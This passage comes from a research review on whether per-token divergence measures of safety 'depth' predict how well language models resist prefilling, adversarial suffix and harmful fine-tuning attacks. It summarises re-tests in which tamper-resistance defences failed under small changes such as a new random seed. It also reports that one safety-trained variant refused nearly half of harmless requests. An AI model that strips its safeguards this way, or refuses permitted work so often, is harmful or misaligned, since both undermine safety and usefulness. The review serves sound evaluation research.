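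Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on shallow safety training, showed how easily this can happen when they re-tested two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. One of them, Representation Noising (RepNoise), tries to remove harmful information from a model by pushing its internal activations for harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

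Qi, Wei and colleagues used the same released model, code, training data and settings, but shuffled the order of the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The original result was within the range of the new ones, so it wasn't wrong, but it didn't show what an attacker could achieve by repeating the attack.

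The other defence, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), tries to prepare a model for later attacks by simulating them during training. Its developers reported resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was "tractable". Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the version meant to keep a model from recovering knowledge useful for biological weapons. As with the first defence, changing only the random seed made it fail in some runs. Other small changes, such as reimplementing the training code or using a different prompt format in the test, also weakened one or both defences.

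A claim about a model's safety should specify the attacks and the amount of effort it covers, just as a safe's rating may certify that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Some users weaken a model's safety by accident, while attackers try to remove it. With warm-up, the augmented model gave harmful responses to at most 1.5% of requests after training on harmless data, so it holds up well against accidental damage.

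Its resistance to a deliberate attacker is less certain. Qi and colleagues tested it with one main learning rate, a fixed number of passes and small sets of harmful data. An attacker with the weights could vary all of these and keep the most harmful result, and so could probably exceed the 55.2% success rate they measured for harmful examples.

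## Does the measure rank newer models and training methods correctly?

Nobody appears to have shown that per-token divergence can rank models or training methods by how well they resist attacks. Qi and colleagues varied the length of the harmful beginnings in their recovery training and found large differences in resistance, but published a divergence profile for only one of the resulting models. Kumar and colleagues measured signed suppression for two training methods on three models, and the method with more suppression was harder to attack on all three. However, the rate of harmful responses to ordinary requests would have predicted the same result.

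### What a predictive measure would have to do

A measure predicts resistance if someone can use it to rank a new model against others before any attack. A measure unrelated to safety still has an even chance of ranking two models correctly. Five models have 120 possible orders, so a fully correct ranking is unlikely to be luck.

Researchers would also have to choose the depth score before they see the attack results. A divergence profile has a value at every position, and they could summarise it as a total, an average over some range, or the position where the curve falls below half its peak. If they try 20 unrelated scores and accept any correlation that would arise by chance one time in 20, at least one will pass by chance about 64% of the time.

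Some of the attacks should look different from the training data, so prefilling alone is not enough for models trained on recovery examples.

The score should also provide information that the ordinary refusal rate doesn't. A model that refuses more reliably when nobody is attacking it will often resist attacks better too, and researchers can measure its refusal rate without access to the base model. The depth score is most useful when it distinguishes between models that look equally safe in an ordinary test.

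### Eight models that look equally safe

An appendix to the paper by Qi and colleagues comes close to such a test. They retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on safety recovery examples, varying either the maximum length of the harmful beginnings or how often a training example included one. This produced seven retrained versions, including the augmented model. Without a prefill, these seven and the original all had an attack success rate of zero, so an ordinary safety test would not distinguish them.

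Prefilling separated them clearly. The table gives the attack success rates for the first series.

| Longest harmful beginning in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 8.8% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
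| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens (augmented model) | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Training on longer response beginnings gave better protection against every prefill of 20 tokens or more. The protection extended past the trained lengths and weakened gradually as prefills got longer. With a 160-token prefill, a model trained on beginnings of at most 25 tokens still gave less than half as many harmful responses as the original model.

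At 5 tokens, the order is different. The version trained on up to 25 tokens had the lowest rate, and the augmented model's rate was about three times as high. The gap is only about six requests out of 330, so it may be noise, but the training data could plausibly explain it. Each version was trained on about 1,280 harmful beginnings. The augmented model was trained on fewer short ones because its beginnings were spread over 100 possible lengths, with about 13 examples of each, compared with about 51 when the limit is 25. If the difference is real, no single depth score can rank these models correctly for every prefill, and researchers would have to compare divergence at the position where the prefill ends.

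In the second series, the longest harmful beginning stayed at 100 tokens. Raising the share of examples with a harmful beginning from a quarter to all of them reduced the success rate from 6.4% to 2.4% with 40-token prefills, and from 14.8% to 5.2% with 160-token prefills. Qi and colleagues call this improvement monotonic, which is true for prefills of 40 tokens or more. With shorter prefills, a few neighbouring settings are out of order by one to three requests.

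Qi and colleagues published a divergence profile for the augmented model but not for the other six versions. If divergence measures depth as intended, the curve for the version trained on up to 5 tokens should drop early, and the others should stay high for longer. Anyone who retrained these models could check whether divergence just after the twentieth token ranks them in the same order as the 20-token prefill does. A correct ranking would show that divergence can detect differences that an ordinary test misses. But all seven versions come from one model and one kind of training, so this test would not separate the effect of divergence from the effect of practice at recovering.

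### More suppression and fewer successful attacks

Kumar and colleagues tested more models and a different kind of training, using DPO on versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that had no built-in refusals. Their method, Staged-Competence, orders the training pairs by difficulty. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's response is already closer in meaning to the safe response than to the harmful one. Training goes through three stages of increasing difficulty and gradually adds the harder pairs within each stage.

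Depth was measured by calculating signed suppression at each position up to 128 in 200 harmful responses from the test portion of the preference data. The total was about three times as large for Staged-Competence as for standard DPO in all three models. Between positions 20 and 100, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

The table compares the two methods under prefilling with 20 harmful tokens and under adversarial suffixes. The last two columns give the harmful response rate without an attack, averaged over three test sets.

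| Model | Prefilling, standard | Prefilling, staged | Suffix, standard | Suffix, staged | No attack, standard | No attack, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 31.6% | 13.4% | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 2.7% | 10.3% | 2.6% |

Attacks succeeded less often in all three models when suppression was higher, but the increase in suppression did not predict the size of the improvement. Suppression roughly tripled in each model, while the success rate of prefilling attacks fell by 30% in LLaMA, 61% in Qwen and 55% in Yi. Kumar and colleagues do not give separate suppression figures for each model in the text, so it is hard to check whether the model with the most suppression was also the most resistant.

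Prefilling also worked surprisingly often given how strongly training had suppressed the harmful responses. With natural logarithms, an average of 3.3 means that standard DPO had made a typical token of these responses about 27 times less likely, even deep into the response, yet prefilling succeeded in 34% to 60% of cases. At 9.0, a typical token is about 8,000 times less likely, and prefilling still worked on LLaMA in 29% of cases. The model may have learned to avoid these particular wordings while continuing harmfully in others. The responses also came from the same data as the training pairs, while the prefills came from a different dataset, so suppression may have been weaker on the attack's text.

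Kumar and colleagues see the deeper suppression as an explanation for the better resistance to prefilling. But on two of the three models, the success rate of suffix attacks, which mainly target the opening tokens, fell more than that of prefilling, by 56% on LLaMA and 84% on Yi. Staged-Competence therefore seems to have strengthened the opening tokens as well as the later ones.

#### Whether suppression adds anything to the ordinary rate

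The harmful response rate without an attack fell along with the attack success rates, and it may be the simpler predictor. Kumar and colleagues tested five training methods on each of the three models, which gives 30 pairs of methods to compare within a model. In 27 of these pairs, the method with the lower harmful response rate without an attack also had the lower prefilling success rate. Of the other three pairs, two were in the wrong order and one was a tie, and in all three the prefilling rates differed by less than two percentage points. Across all 15 combinations of model and method, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.92, based on the published averages.

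A depth score would have to improve on that. The published curves cover only two of the five methods, so they can't show whether signed suppression does. Two of the remaining methods would make a good test. DPO measures progress relative to a reference model, and its updates on a training pair shrink once the model has moved far enough from the reference. Staged-Competence replaces the reference with the current model after each stage, so training can move the model further each time. This alone might explain much of the threefold increase in suppression.

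Curri-DPO, an older method, also replaces the reference between stages, while Sqrt-Competence never does. If replacing the reference causes most of the suppression, Curri-DPO should show more suppression than Sqrt-Competence. But prefilling succeeded more often against Curri-DPO on Yi (24.9% compared with 19.6%), and the two methods were within two points of each other on LLaMA and Qwen. In that case, suppression might rank the two methods incorrectly, while the ordinary rate ranked them correctly on Yi.

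Results across model sizes offer another check on the measure. When Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3 at three sizes, Staged-Competence lowered the average attack success rate by 5 points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 26 to 27 points at 4 and 8 billion. A good depth score should likewise differ only slightly between the methods in the smallest model and more in the other two. These results come from single training runs, so they support only a rough comparison.

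The ordinary rate predicted so well partly because it varied widely, from 2.6% to 38.1%. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original releases of the same three models, whose refusals were intact, no harmful response rate exceeded 6.7%, and most were below 1%. They report results for these releases only on ordinary requests. Depth might be more useful for these releases, for the same reason as in the experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

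### Position in a response that begins with reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer, so a refusal may come thousands of tokens into the response. *SAVeR²* trains such models to judge the request's intent in their reasoning and then refuse if it is harmful. It first briefly fine-tunes them on 100 prompts, then uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the safety of the reasoning, the harmlessness of the whole response, agreement between reasoning and answer, and usefulness. The models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the full model with 671 billion.

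The paper's divergence profiles use the reasoning model just before safety training as the "base", so they isolate the effect of safety training better than a comparison with a pretrained model would. Divergence stays high on harmful requests and low on general ones. The paper does not reduce the profiles to a depth score.

Without an attack, the SAVeR² model and three competing models all responded safely to every request tested from AdvBench. Under adversarial suffixes, the SAVeR² model stayed safe in 96% of cases and the competitors in 84% to 89%. Under two attacks in which another language model rewrites the request, the SAVeR² model stayed safe in 98% of cases both times, and the competitors in 84% to 98%. Depth scores for all four models would have been a small but useful test, because their refusal rates without an attack could not be used to rank them. The attacks did not include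 prefilling, decoding manipulation or harmful fine-tuning.

Token position is hard to interpret in these models. Training allowed responses of up to 15,360 tokens, and the reasoning takes up a different share of each. At position 1,000, the model may still be analysing the request in one response and be well into the answer in another. Averaging across responses at that position therefore mixes training's effect on the reasoning with its effect on the answer. The opening tokens also lose their special role, because they begin the reasoning and usually don't settle whether the model will refuse.

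A safe answer doesn't imply safe reasoning either. On a benchmark that scores the two separately, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method scored 98.3% for its answers but 12.3% for its reasoning. The SAVeR² model scored 99.8% and 76.3%. A single divergence profile over the whole response could not show whether the models differed in their reasoning or their answers.

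It would be clearer to measure one profile from the start of the reasoning and another from the start of the answer. For the second profile, researchers must decide what reasoning to put before the answer. If that reasoning concludes that the request is harmful, both models will probably refuse, and the divergence will be low however well the training worked. If it accepts the request, the profile can show whether the safety-trained model is still more likely than the base model to refuse. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with models that write a short assessment first, as in *ShallowDefend*.

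High divergence on harmful requests can also come with too many refusals of harmless ones. A version of the SAVeR² model trained without harmless prompts refused 47.7% of harmless requests on average, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced this to 22.3%, and safety fell by only three points. A divergence profile measured on harmful requests could look much the same for both versions.

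### Missing comparisons across current models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that correlates a divergence-based depth score with attack success across models. For newer families such as Llama 4 or gpt-oss, it also found no standard divergence profile, which compares an aligned model with its pretrained base on fixed harmful answers. Such work may exist under another name.

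*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tests a related measure, entropy, which describes how varied a model's output is. Entropy correlated negatively with attack success in all four models tested, from −0.61 for Gemma3-27B to −0.84 for Qwen3-8B, so attacks succeeded more often when the output was less varied. But each correlation describes variation within one model, so it doesn't show whether entropy ranks different models correctly. Entropy also isn't measured against a base model.

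*Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) uses KL divergence to compare models under attack. It slightly alters the numbers that represent the input and measures how far the output can change without raising an alarm. The two models it compares, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, are small pretrained models, so the results can't show how deep safety training goes.

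Newer work sometimes treats the divergence profile itself as evidence of depth. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* reports a divergence of nearly 8 at later positions and about 5 elsewhere, and takes this and the spread of safety-related words as confirmation that its method is deep. But it measures the divergence between a response before and after the method has improved it, so the figures aren't comparable with those for an aligned model and its base. They also don't establish that a higher curve means more resistance.

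Other researchers have collected much of the attack data that a proper comparison would need. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters, using attacks that included fixing the opening of the model's response. The gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next and Gemma3 families were the safest. Newer models were not always safer. For example, GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2024.

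The same study found that the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 were consistently less safe than the models they came from. Learning to reason at length changes a model's responses from the first token, so the distilled models may diverge strongly from those earlier models. They would be a good test of whether a depth score rises after any large change, even one that makes a model less safe.

The comparison also depends on which base models are public. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) lists 23 open-weight models by training stage. Six base models on the list have a clear instruction-tuned partner: Qwen3 at 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-4-Scout. The list has no base model for gpt-oss, one of the safest families, so researchers can't compute a standard profile for it.

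### The smallest study that could settle the question

Comparing the six released pairs would be an easy first step, but with only six models, a correlation between depth and resistance would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The models also differ in size, data and developer, any of which could affect both depth and resistance.

A better study would train several versions of each of a few models with public base versions. Four models would be enough, for example Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. Five versions of each would give 20 models to compare.

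| Version | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The released aligned model | Gives a starting point |
| Further training on ordinary refusals | Shows what extra refusal training does |
| Further training on safety recovery examples | Raises late divergence and gives practice at recovering |
| DPO with complete harmful answers as the rejected responses | Raises late divergence without practice at recovering |
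| A new writing style, taught on harmless requests | Raises divergence without teaching refusals |

The researchers would train the last three versions until their average divergence between positions 20 and 100 was about the same. If divergence predicts resistance, these versions should be about equally hard to attack. If the version trained on recovery examples is much more resistant to prefilling than the DPO version, the kind of training matters more than the depth. If the version with a new style is as easy to attack as the released model, its divergence overstates its resistance. The researchers could then split each total into the change in refusing and the change in wording, and check whether the change in refusing alone would have made a better score.

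The depth score would be defined in advance as that same average, and the people running the attacks should not know it. The harmful answers used for the profile and for prefilling should come from different sources, so that the two measurements don't agree just because they share a text. Besides prefilling, the attacks should include decoding manipulation, rewritten requests and a short round of harmful fine-tuning. Measuring signed suppression and recovery probability on the same answers would show whether either works better than the depth score.

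The ordinary refusal rate needs a more sensitive test than usual, because a model that gives no harmful responses to 330 requests could still have a true harmful-response rate of up to about 0.9%. Models that all score zero may therefore differ by enough to matter. Sampling 50 responses to each request would reveal most of these differences. The researchers could then predict the attack results for one of the four models from the other three, first using only the ordinary rate and then adding depth. Depth is worth measuring if adding it consistently improves the prediction.

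This would not require a large laboratory. The main experiments by Kumar and colleagues involved 45 training runs and took 450 to 600 hours on a single graphics processor, including evaluation. At that rate, 20 models would take 200 to 270 hours, plus time for repeated runs and the extra attacks.
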